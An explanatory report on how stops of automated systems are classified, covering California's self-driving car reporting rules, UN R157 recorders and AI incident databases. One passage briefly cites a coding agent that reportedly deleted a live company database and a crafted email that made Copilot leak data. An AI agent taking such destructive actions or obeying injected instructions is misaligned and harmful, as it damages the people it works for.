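# Taxonomies of reasons for stopping an AI system and why they matter

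## What counts as a stop and what a reason code records

A reason code is an entry from a fixed list that records why an automated system stopped. A stop here means any event in which the system ceases its task, whether the system itself, a person or a public authority causes it. Factories keep lists of reason codes for their machines, regulators keep them for self-driving cars, and the software that runs a language model attaches a short code to each reply when the reply ends. Incident categories are similar to reason codes, but the keepers of accident and failure databases use them to sort harmful or nearly harmful events by cause, harm or mechanism. A taxonomy is a list of either kind, together with the rules for applying it.

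### Five answers to one question

Suppose a driverless car reaches unusual roadworks, where a contractor has closed half the road with a ragged line of plastic drums and a worker is waving traffic through by hand. The car slows, stops in the travel lane and stays there for twenty minutes, until an employee of the operating company arrives and drives it away. The company has to record why the car stopped, and at least five answers are correct.

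The drums across the car's path were the trigger, the immediate condition that set off the stop. The root cause is the underlying fault or circumstance whose removal would have prevented the stop. Here, it might be that the software's training had included very few workers giving hand signals. A record could also name who or what initiated the stop, which was the driving software in this case but could have been a remote employee or a police officer. It could give the consequence, a lane blocked for twenty minutes and a fire engine that had to take another route. Or it could name the party responsible, probably the operating company, but perhaps the contractor if the drums were in the wrong place.

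Each answer needs a different code. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) 2026 rules for testing self-driving cars, provides for something close to each of the five.

| Question | Answer at the roadworks | Nearest place in California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| What was the trigger? | Drums across the lane | Report of hard braking: type of object that the car perceived |
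| What was the root cause? | Few hand signals in the training data | Report of system failures: "underlying causes" |
| Who or what initiated the stop? | The driving software | Permit application: plan for stops that the software or a remote employee starts |
| What was the consequence? | A blocked lane and a delayed fire engine | Report of immobilized cars: minutes stopped, emergency vehicles blocked |
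| Who is responsible? | The company, or the contractor | Police notice to the manufacturer of an alleged traffic violation |

Separate forms keep most of these answers apart, but the list of "underlying causes" mixes them. Its nine entries are software issues, hardware issues, the actions of other road users, weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies, and collisions. An employee coding the stop at the roadworks could truthfully choose construction, which is the trigger, or a software issue, which is the root cause. If the car had hit a drum, a collision would have been a third true answer, although a collision is usually a consequence. Manufacturers must also describe the causes in plain language, which helps people who read individual reports but does little for those who only count the codes.

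The driverless car in the example would not appear in that report, because the report covers cars with a test driver in the seat who had to take over. The stop would go into the report of immobilized cars. The required fields there cover how long the car stood, how people got it moving and what it blocked, but not the cause. The DMV can request the contributing factors separately.

Trigger and root cause are the hardest pair to separate in practice. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company's own account of that day, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. The dark signals were the trigger,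 but several things pass the test for a root cause. The cars would not have waited if the power had stayed on, if there had been no confirmation rule, or if there had been enough capacity to answer every request at once. Waymo blamed the city's gridlock chiefly on the scale of the outage. It attributed its own part to the confirmation rule, which dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of the fleet, and it began sending the cars information about outages so they could decide for themselves more often. Identifying a root cause is thus partly a decision about how far back to trace the chain of causes, and people tend to end the search at something they can change.

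The purpose of a reason code determines which of the five answers matters. Engineers who have to repair the system need the root cause. Anyone comparing companies or years needs a stable list and a common measure of activity. Regulators often look first at the consequence. Settling a dispute over blame requires knowing who initiated the stop and who was responsible for the conditions that led to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that one AI incident database can usefully hold both a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms, because they answer different questions. It treats conflicting definitions of "incident" as a more serious problem, since legal duties depend on the definition.

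### Three scales of stop

The car at the roadworks ended a single run. A run is one ride for a car, one cycle for a factory machine and one reply for a language model. A company can also stop a whole fleet or product by pausing a service or rolling back a software version. A public authority can order a stop by suspending a permit or having a model withdrawn.

A reason code can be accurate for a single stop but misleading about many stops taken together. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park. A car that parked that evening may have had no trouble with any traffic light, and "operator instruction" would be an accurate code for its stop. But a table of stops with that code would not show that there had been a power cut.

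ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. On November 11, 2026, the DMV ordered the company off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then voluntarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets, as it had done in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones. Because the danger came from cars that kept driving when they should have stopped, a tally of halted rides, however carefully coded, could have missed the problem that led to the DMV's order.

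An authority's stop can also be partial. Waymo's cars kept running on surface streets throughout. Under the testing rules, the California DMV can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or require a person on board, instead of suspending the permit.

### How the lists are built

The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require the categories at any level of a list to be mutually exclusive, so that each case fits only one, and exhaustive, so that each case fits at least one. California's list of causes fails the first condition, as the roadworks example showed. Meeting both conditions is difficult, and Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether lists of AI incidents can do so without becoming too coarse to be informative.

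The usual way to make a list exhaustive is to add a residual category, such as "other" or "unknown", for whatever the list does not name. In the international classification of occupations, code 22 covers health professionals, 226 covers other health professionals, and 2269 covers health professionals "not elsewhere classified". Legal rules also use residual categories. The California DMV lists ten grounds for suspending a permit to test driverless cars, and the tenth is "any other reason giving the department good cause" to find an unreasonable risk.

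"Other" and "unknown" mean different things, and the UN Statistics Division advises against putting vague answers into a residual category. It advises coders to record a vague answer at whatever level of detail it supports, or to give it a supplementary code such as "response unidentifiable". For a stop, "other" would mean that somebody knows the reason but it isn't on the list, while "unknown" would mean that nobody has established the reason. Many "other" cases suggest that the list needs a new entry, whereas many "unknown" cases point to poor logs or hasty investigation. If the list merges the two, its owner can't tell from the codes which problem they have.

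California's nine causes form a flat list, whereas a hierarchical list divides broad categories into narrower ones. For example, *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 failures of software built from several AI components into five categories and 23 narrower failure modes. The largest category, failures in retrieving documents, holds 38 incidents. One mode within it, a mismatch between users' queries and the stored documents, accounts for 11 incidents, or 7.3% of the total. The narrower modes are more useful for repair, but each soon contains very few cases. A coder can still use the broad categories when nobody recorded a failure's details.

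Lists also differ in whether a case can have more than one label. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches in its catalogue of 487 public disclosures about AI agents, systems that act through software tools or in the physical world. Each record has exactly one causal role: the agent acted (380 records), the AI was a target (69), a person acted on its output (36), or a tester merely elicited the behavior (2). A record can have several codes for the mechanism of the failure, so the mechanisms' shares can add up to more than 100%. With multiple labels, the stop at the roadworks could be both "construction" and "software issue", which would describe it more accurately than either label alone but make the results harder to tally.

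A cleaner solution is to give each question its own field. Kumar and colleagues record whether harm occurred separately from what the agent did. Their catalog includes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, and a demonstration by researchers a month earlier that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. The agent acted in both cases, but only the first is coded as realized harm.

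### What counts as one event

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). This could be counted as one traffic jam or as dozens of stops. Each vehicle counts separately on California's form for immobilized cars, but the form has a field to mark cases in which several cars from one manufacturer block a lane within 50 meters of each other. This field matters because such stops are not always independent. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in the December blackout were blocking others, so clearing the jam could depend on which car moved first.

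Databases of AI incidents have also had to write rules for what counts as one case. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, which includes any later lawsuit, fine or recall. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates to reach their 487, counting a campaign once even if it left many traces.

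Repetition is harder to handle than duplication. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) points out that an unchanged AI system can harm different people in nearly the same way. A database meant to record every instance would need a way to handle these repeats. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the "variant", a later event that involves the same causes, similar harms and the same system. It is listed under the first incident of its kind but has its own number so that people can cite it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups incidents much more broadly, placing two in the same failure mode if the same concrete fix would detect or prevent both. General advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a fix.

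The choice of counting rule can change a total severalfold. Suppose three cars from one fleet halt at the same roadworks within an hour. Two weeks later, a fourth halts at similar roadworks in another city, and a fifth, in a third city, misreads the traffic drums and drives in among the workers. Counting vehicles gives five events, and counting continuous episodes gives three. The rule for variants gives two incidents, because the four halts share a cause and a harm while the fifth car created a different danger. If a live feed of lane closures would have prevented all five, there is one failure mode. A city sending tow trucks needs the number of vehicles, while an engineer planning the repair needs the number of failure modes.

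Even a count with a clear unit needs a denominator that measures how much the system was doing. A fleet with 30 stops in a million miles has 0.03 stops per thousand miles. A fleet with 12 stops in 10,000 miles has 1.2, which is forty times as high despite fewer stops. The California DMV therefore collects the monthly mileage of each test car. Miles are not always the best denominator, because a fleet that keeps to quiet suburbs may pass few roadworks. The fairest rate for the stop in the example would be stops per set of roadworks encountered, which would require counting the roadworks. Waymo's account of the blackout comes close to such a measure. It gives the number of dark signals its cars crossed successfully, more than 7,000, but not the number of cars that were held up.

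Catalogs of public incidents generally lack a denominator. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records, of which 184 (38%) involved realized harm. That percentage depends on the mix of sources, so it doesn't measure the danger of deploying an agent. Only 5 of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involved harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from attacks and failures in the field. Another hundred harmless demonstrations would lower the 38% to about 31% without making any agent safer. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates because nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble over the same period.

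## Self-driving cars: disengagement, system failure and immobilization reports

From September 2014 to April 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report disengagements, times when a car's autonomous mode switched off because of a failure or a safety need. The California DMV then replaced disengagement reports with three narrower ones, on system failures, immobilized cars and hard braking. The new reports are more frequent and contain more exact measurements, but they leave out some stops that the old rule covered, and they no longer include a cause for cars with nobody at the wheel.

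### The old definition and the old form

The last version of the old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the autonomous technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to switch it off and take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, the second condition was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required the deactivation. Taking over simply to park at the end of a shift did not count as a disengagement.

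Companies filed disengagement reports once a year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, choosing from six types that ranged from interstate to parking facility, and stated whether the car had a driver at the time. They also reported who or what initiated it (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and described what caused it in language a non-technical reader could understand. The reports also listed the miles each car drove autonomously each month.

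The entry for cause was the weak part of the form. The rule gave weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, emergencies, and collisions as examples of causes. None of these is a fault in the car, although half of the definition was about such faults, so companies had to describe those faults in their own words.

Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit campaign group, complained that the reports for 2017 gave reasons such as "unwanted maneuver" and "perception discrepancies" without saying what they meant. The DMV made eight companies, including Waymo, GM Cruise, Nissan and Zoox, explain their reasons. Waymo, which had listed perception discrepancies among its most frequent reasons, explained that in such an event a part of the car's perception system, such as a camera, radar or lidar (a laser rangefinder), "fails to detect an object correctly".

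That explanation places the fault in the car's perception rather than, for example, its path planning. It does not distinguish a car that missed a pedestrian from one that braked for a pedestrian who wasn't there, though these faults are dangerous in different ways. Consumer Watchdog also wanted a breakdown of how often the cameras and the lidars had each failed. Researchers who wanted totals across companies had to sort all these phrases into their own categories.

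### Simulating what would have happened

The old definition relied heavily on the word "requires". Whether safety required a takeover depends on what the car would have done without one, which nobody can observe because the driver did take over. Some companies used counterfactual simulations to decide. Engineers start from the car's recording of the seconds before the takeover, remove the driver's intervention and let the driving software continue in a virtual copy of the scene. If the simulated car hits something or comes too close, the company reports the takeover. If the simulated car slows down in good time, the company concludes that safety did not require the takeover and leaves it out.

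There is a decent case for using simulation to decide which takeovers count, because it removes an incentive to delay them. A good test driver takes over early, before anyone can be sure that the software has made a mistake. If every early takeover counted against a company, the one with the most careful drivers would look the worst, and a manager could improve the figures by telling drivers to wait longer.

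But the simulated scene is partly guesswork. Once the virtual car leaves the real car's path, the recording no longer shows how a cyclist or an oncoming driver would have reacted, so engineers have to model their behavior. A pedestrian the sensors missed may also be missing from the simulation, which would then show no collision even if the virtual car drove through the spot where the person stood. The company also runs the simulation itself and decides what distance counts as too close.

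The filter a company uses to decide which takeovers to report can affect its reported rate more than the quality of its cars does. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and in each fleet the test drivers take over 200 times because a situation looks unsafe. One company reports all 200, a rate of 2 per thousand miles. The other simulates what would have happened without each takeover, finds that 20 cases would have ended badly, and reports only those, a rate of 0.2 per thousand miles. A reader of the two reports would conclude that the second company's cars were ten times as reliable, even though the cars may be identical.

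### Rates that nobody could compare

People compared the disengagement rates anyway. Consumer Watchdog concluded from the 2017 reports that the best test cars could go no more than 5,596 miles without a human taking over, and that most could go only a few hundred. These figures are miles divided by reported disengagements, so they depend on the car, the caution of its test drivers, the difficulty of the roads and the company's rule for which takeovers to leave out. Outsiders could not use the reports to separate these factors.

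The companies thought that the reports exaggerated failures, while the campaigners thought that they concealed them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, summarizes the companies' comments that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine operational reasons, particularly with a driver on board, and do not necessarily indicate that the system failed. Both complaints could be true, since one company might filter out many disengagements and another hardly any.

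When it announced the last annual reports, the California DMV warned that they "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). Test cars drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025.

Those miles exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. When a company moved its most dependable cars from testing into a paid service, the reports stopped including those cars' miles and disengagements. They then covered only the experimental cars, so a company's published disengagement rate could get worse while its fleet as a whole improved.

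### Why the DMV dropped the disengagement

The California DMV's draft rules of April 2025 kept the disengagement report, and the companies opposed what they saw as an expansion of it. The department received 80 written comments and heard 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco. By December 2025, it had decided to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, a change it announced in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The final rules took effect on April 28, 2026.

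The companies had argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all describe much the same event, in which the system stops driving, and that disengagements are the least directly connected to safety. The DMV accepted this, concluding that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". In the same document, it also listed the removal of this reporting among the measures that reduce the burden on companies.

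Part of this reasoning depends on an inaccurate description of the old rule. The DMV said the rule had "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the definition above covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety. Routine deactivations were never reportable, and precautionary ones were reportable only if the precaution turned out to be necessary.

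Some companies may have reported more than they had to, which would explain the department's impression and would be another reason the rates were not comparable. But in that case the problem was how companies applied the definition. An instruction about which takeovers to count, and whether companies could use simulation to exclude any, might have fixed this while preserving a series of reports that went back more than a decade.

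### System failures with a driver on board

The replacement for the disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition also covers situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A company that tests with a driver on board must report every time the driver took over in response to such a failure.

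One sentence of the rule makes "all" such failures reportable, but the DMV's explanation limits the duty to failures that led to a takeover. If a car detects its own fault and pulls over before the driver does anything, the company apparently doesn't have to report the failure.

The report contains the date and time, the coordinates to four decimal places (roughly ten meters) and the underlying causes. The nine categories of cause are the five circumstances from the old rule plus four additions: software issues, hardware issues, the actions of other road users, and loss of communication. The old rule had no category for software or hardware issues, which led to the term "perception discrepancy". The company must now state the type of software or hardware issue, but the rule does not list the types, so companies could again use their own terms. The rule still requires a plain-language description.

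The list fits its own definition poorly, because only malfunctions are reportable but most of the nine categories name something outside the car. Heavy rain can cause a malfunction but isn't one, so a company that selects "weather conditions" has reported a malfunction without identifying it. The list also has no entry for "other" or "unknown", so a company that has not yet found the cause must still pick one of the nine.

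The new report no longer shows who initiated the takeover. The old form showed whether the software had requested it or the driver had noticed a problem. This is useful to know before a company removes the driver, because a system can stop itself only if it detects that it has failed, and will otherwise keep driving.

The California DMV requires companies to report every failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. If a camera fails and the driver takes over, the company can no longer omit the event on the grounds that the simulated car would have stopped safely.

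But the clause helps only after someone has established that there was a failure. For example, a test driver might take over because the car is drifting toward a parked van. If engineers replay the scene in simulation and find that the software would have corrected its course a moment later, they may well decide that nothing malfunctioned and there is nothing to report. The rule forbids using a simulation to excuse a failure, but it does not cover using one to help establish that no failure took place.

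An even harder case is a car whose sensors and software all work as designed but which misjudges a scene its designers did not foresee. The old text covered a takeover in that situation because safety required it. Whether the new text covers it depends on whether the company regards a bad decision by intact software as a malfunction, which the phrase "degraded or inhibited" leaves unclear.

San Francisco's transport agency raised a version of this objection before the DMV adopted the rules. In a letter written with the city's police and fire departments, SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but it called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than the old one. It asked to see the reporting template and its data dictionary, which defines each field, to judge whether they would remove the subjectivity. The criticism seems right about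 the definition itself. Companies share a term taken from a standard by SAE International, an engineering body, but the definition sets no numerical threshold for "reliably", so each company decides for itself when its system fell short.

### Immobilized cars

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so the California DMV uses a different reportable event for it, the vehicle immobilization. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, and somebody must retrieve it or drive it, on the scene or remotely. The DMV requires eleven entries for each immobilization.

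| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Time | Date and time of day |
| Place | Coordinates to four decimal places |
| Car | 17-character vehicle identification number |
| Road | Speed limit, in meters per second |
| Duration | Minutes until a person drove the car, on the scene or remotely |
| Earlier efforts | Attempts by the driving system, by remote assistance or by other means |
| Removal | Who or what moved the car: test driver, remote driver, remote assistant's command, first responder, company employee, tow truck, other |
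| Emergency vehicles | Whether the car blocked an active emergency vehicle, or a police or fire station |
| Emergency scenes | Whether the car interfered with an active emergency |
| Railways | Whether the car stood on rail tracks |
| Other cars | Whether cars from the same company blocked a lane within 50 meters of each other at the same time |

Almost everything here describes the stop's consequences or how it ended. Duration is a good measure because a blocked lane does more harm the longer it stays blocked. SFMTA reported that San Francisco's emergency crews had waited up to 90 minutes for company staff to arrive, sometimes while several cars were obstructing their work.

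The reports have no field for the cause, or even the trigger. An outsider with the exact times and places could infer some of the triggers by comparing the reports with records of power cuts, storms or roadworks, but this would not reveal a software fault.

The rules for deployed cars leave the same gap. The California DMV's deployment rules require the same eleven fields for paid robotaxis and other cars that can drive without human backup (Levels 4 and 5 on SAE's scale). Companies file quarterly instead of monthly, and they have to report an immobilization only once they receive notice of it. For privately owned cars in non-commercial use, companies may leave out the time, the place and the identification number, so those reports can't even be compared with outside records.

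Level 3 cars drive themselves but rely on a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take over. Companies that test self-driving cars with a human driver report system failures, and so do makers of Level 3 cars after deployment. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, lists the reports required under each permit.

| Operation | Report of stops | Categories for cause | Report of hard braking | Frequency |
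|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | System failures | Yes | Yes | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Immobilizations | No | Yes | Monthly |
| Deployment, Level 3 | System failures | Unclear | No | Quarterly |
| Deployment, Levels 4 and 5 | Immobilizations | No | No | Quarterly |

The "unclear" seems to come from a drafting error. The Level 3 deployment rule refers to paragraph (c) of the testing rule for the report's contents, but paragraph (c) contains the deadline and the template. The list of causes is in paragraph (d), though the template presumably includes them too.

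The table also shows an improvement on the old system. Deployed robotaxis had no disengagement reports, but their operators now have to report cars that get stuck. However, the DMV doesn't automatically receive the reason a car got stuck, and these cars have no driver to describe what happened.

SFMTA expected companies to undercount immobilizations. It asked who decides whether a lane is "active", and whether the apron of a fire station counts when no fire engine is using it. It doubted that companies can judge when their cars are interfering with an emergency, and described a recent incident in which cars drove too close to an emergency scene and then could not move because the responders were too close to them. It suggested that the DMV check the reports against police and fire department information. The adopted rule does not include this check, and it kept the word "active" everywhere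 SFMTA had objected to it.

The city also wanted mileage by county and large city, but the DMV collects a total for each car without a breakdown by place. Anyone can count the immobilizations in San Francisco from their coordinates, but cannot calculate how many occurred per mile driven there.

### Hard braking

The braking report covers a car that is still driving itself. The California DMV requires it on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, when the system brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour). At just over the minimum braking rate, slowing the car that much takes about 0.6 seconds.

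Here the company does code the trigger, by the type of object the system perceived: another vehicle, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, an object on the road, a roadside object, or no recognized object. It also reports the distance to the object, the closing speed, the reduction in the car's speed, and the peak braking rate.

This is the most consistent of the new codes, because a computer can fill it in by the same rule every time. Companies had asked for data that they could collect automatically, and the DMV also dropped a plan to require applicants for changes to a driverless permit to describe every factor behind each braking event. However, the code records only how the car's software classified what it detected, which may be wrong. If the software mistakes a blowing plastic bag for a child, the correct entry is "vulnerable road user", and the report would not reveal the mistake.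 Only the entry "no recognized object" is enough by itself to suggest a possible fault.

The speed threshold caused a sharper dispute. The DMV wanted to keep harmless maneuvers out of the figures and reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. SFMTA answered that San Francisco, where most of the state's automated driving had taken place, has virtually no streets other than freeways with limits of 35 mph or above, so the city would probably produce no braking reports. Cars can kill pedestrians at lower speeds, and are least likely to encounter them on freeways. SFMTA asked the DMV to at least include all hard braking that involved a vulnerable road user, but the adopted rule does not do this.

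The two sides were thinking of different dangers. A threshold of 35 miles per hour makes sense if the worry is that a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, but much less sense if the worry is that it notices a pedestrian too late. SFMTA itself conceded that hard braking can be a sign of excellent driving as well as risky driving.

### Three stops under both sets of rules

A test driver in a residential street might see a child running after a ball and take control, although the software has already begun to slow the car. Under the old text, the company had to report this only if safety required the takeover. It could run a simulation to check, and would probably have left the event out because the car was already slowing. According to the DMV's later account of the old rule, the company should have reported it. Under the 2026 rules, the company doesn't have to report the takeover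 because nothing malfunctioned. If the driver brakes hard, that isn't reportable either, because the car is no longer in autonomous mode. The missing report matters little if the software would have stopped the car in time, but otherwise a near miss goes unrecorded.

A sensor fault is simpler, at least with a driver on board. Suppose a lidar fails on a road with a 45 mph speed limit, the software sounds an alert, and the driver takes over. The old rule covered this as a detected failure, and the company would have named the technology as the initiator and described the cause in its own terms, perhaps as a "hardware discrepancy". The new rule covers it as a system failure with a hardware cause, regardless of what a simulation predicts, but the report does not include the alert.

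Under the old testing rule, companies still reported a driverless car's deactivation after the same fault as a disengagement and described the cause. Under the new rule, reporting depends on where the car stops. If it stops in a travel lane and an employee has to fetch it, the company files an immobilization report that gives no cause. If it reaches the shoulder, it has achieved a minimal risk condition (the stable, stopped state that such cars seek when they can't continue a trip) outside an active travel lane, and the company files nothing unless the car braked hard on the way. Under the new rule, therefore, the company files a report that lists "hardware" for the same lidar failure only if the car has a driver.

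The last case is a robotaxi that stops behind a delivery truck, blocks the lane for twelve minutes while it waits for help, and drives on after a remote assistant confirms that it may go around. In the DMV's terms, a remote assistant gives a car information or advice but does not drive it. The autonomous mode stayed on, so this was not a disengagement under the old rule, which would have exempted a paid service anyway. It doesn't seem to be an immobilization under the new rule either, because nobody retrieved the car or drove it.

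The form makes this unclear because it lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way the car left the lane. The entry would make sense for a car that an assistant directs to the curb and an employee later collects. It might also lead some companies to report every stall that an assistant resolves while others report none. SFMTA had warned in its letter that, with no minimum duration and no deadline for remote help, a car could wait for 10, 20 or 30 minutes without its company considering it unable to continue. In the San Francisco blackout that same month, Waymo's cars held up traffic while they waited for remote confirmation at traffic lights that had gone dark. Those that then drove on by themselves would not clearly count as immobilized under the current rules.

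### The first filings

Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the DMV's memo set September 30 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. As of early December, the press does not appear to have published any figures from these filings.

When the new reports appear, they will not continue the old series. The last disengagement reports end on November 30, 2025, and the old rule lapsed before the next ones were due, so neither system seems to cover almost nine months of testing. The unit has also changed, so a fall from many disengagements to few system failures would not show whether the cars had improved.

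Waymo cars got stuck after San Francisco's July 4 fireworks, some of them with no power left. The first quarterly report should include each one that blocked an active lane until somebody retrieved it. The company would enter how long the car stood there and whether others from its fleet were stuck within 50 meters, but the form has no place to mention the crowds or an empty battery.

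## How a vehicle's own classification of an event decides how it stops

Companies fill in California's reports after a stop, but by then the car's software has already classified the event. That classification determines whether the car asks a driver to take over, halts where it is or heads for the side of the road. When the sensors detect a condition, the software assigns it to a class and the car carries out the response its designers chose in advance for that class, so a misclassified condition leads to the wrong kind of stop. A recorder also stores a code.

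### Classes and responses fixed in law

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), or R157, writes such a set of classes and responses into law. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake in place of the driver at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate traffic moving in opposite directions. The driver stays in the seat, ready to take over.

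The car usually responds with a transition demand, a request that the driver take back control, and the timing depends on the class of event. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, a storm or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The demand must also be immediate if a sensor fails, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

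The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. The warnings must intensify within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system starts a minimum risk maneuver, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and stops the car, normally braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared.

A severe failure, such as the loss of the brakes or of an essential control unit, allows the system to skip the wait. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds travels about 360 meters, and then needs at least another 160 meters to stop at the normal braking limit. The choice between "system failure" and "severe failure" can therefore move the stopping point by about 360 meters. Manufacturers largely decide which failures count as severe, since they declare which ones will start the maneuver at once.

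R157 has a separate response, the emergency maneuver, for an imminent collision that braking at less than 5 meters per second squared could not prevent. The system brakes as hard as necessary or swerves. The class of event also determines what the car may do after it stops. The system stays on after an emergency maneuver, and a car that has come to a standstill may drive off again by itself. After a minimum risk maneuver, the system switches off and the car must not move until a person acts.

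### What the recorder stores

Every car with such a system must have a recorder that stores 16 kinds of occurrence, each with the date, the time to within a second and the software version. Only two of the 16 have a list of reasons.

| Occurrence | Reasons on the list |
|---|---|
| System activated | None |
| System deactivated | Driver used the off switch; driver overrode the steering; driver accelerated while holding the wheel; driver braked while holding the wheel |
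| Transition demand | Planned event; unplanned event; driver unavailable; driver absent or unbuckled; system failure; driver braked; driver accelerated; driver switched on the turn signal |
| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | None |
| Emergency maneuver: start, end | None |
| Signal that triggers the separate crash recorder | None |
| Detected collision | None |
| Minimum risk maneuver | None |
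| Severe failure: of the lane keeping system, of the vehicle | None |
| Lane change: start, end, abandonment | None |
| Partial move into the next lane to pass an obstacle: start, end | None |

Nine of the twelve reasons concern something the driver did or failed to do. This fits the recorder's purpose, which R157 defines as determining the interactions between the system and the driver. The other three cover everything that can go wrong with the road or the machine. A storm, a fire engine and a load that has fallen off a truck all count as unplanned events. This is enough detail for choosing a response, because the system makes the same demand in each case, but an engineer would need a longer list to find out which of these events the system handles badly.

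The reasons also fail to cover some stops that R157 requires. The system must switch off at the end of a minimum risk maneuver, but all four reasons for deactivation are actions by the driver. During a transition demand, an attentive driver can switch the system off by taking hold of the wheel, and no reason on the list clearly describes that either. A collision that requires the car to stop must lead to a transition demand, but collisions are not listed among the eight reasons for a demand. Such a collision would presumably have to be classified as an "unplanned event", which makes that reason in effect a residual category.

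The list has changed little since 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks amendments to the regulation, the first supplement tied the entry for an abandoned lane change to the maneuver instead of the whole procedure. A car that signals but cancels the lane change before its wheel crosses the line should therefore no longer produce that entry. The next three supplements dealt with other matters. A Council of the EU paper shows that R157 was again among the regulations up for modification in June 2026, so further changes are possible.

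### The newer regulation

That same month, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One part of the package, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gives the contracting parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

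No. 185 is a separate regulation with its own recording rules, so it does not by itself change R157's list. It also has to cover cars that R157 was not written for. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security company's summary, explains that the new rules distinguish between systems that rely on a person to take over and systems that do not. A car without such a person has nobody to receive a transition demand, and most of R157's reasons would not apply to it.

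GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarizes the UN's recommendations for the new recorders. These include coded events, such as activation, fallback responses and exits from the conditions the system was designed for, and continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around events such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction to the draft that would make images mandatory from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it.

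The images may be more useful than any new code. TRL, a British transport research company, notes that a log of fallback maneuvers lets investigators assess whether a system followed the correct response protocol. With codes alone, they can check only whether the response matched the vehicle's classification of the event. They need images or sensor data to check whether that classification was correct.

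### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's redacted analysis is 86 pages long, according to Koopman's (2024) study of the crash and its aftermath.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. The taxi could not have predicted the first collision, and it slowed only slightly in the fraction of a second before it hit her. It then lost track of her. The lidar could detect her legs but not most of her body, according to Carrier Management (2024), and the left wheel ran over her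 before the taxi stopped.

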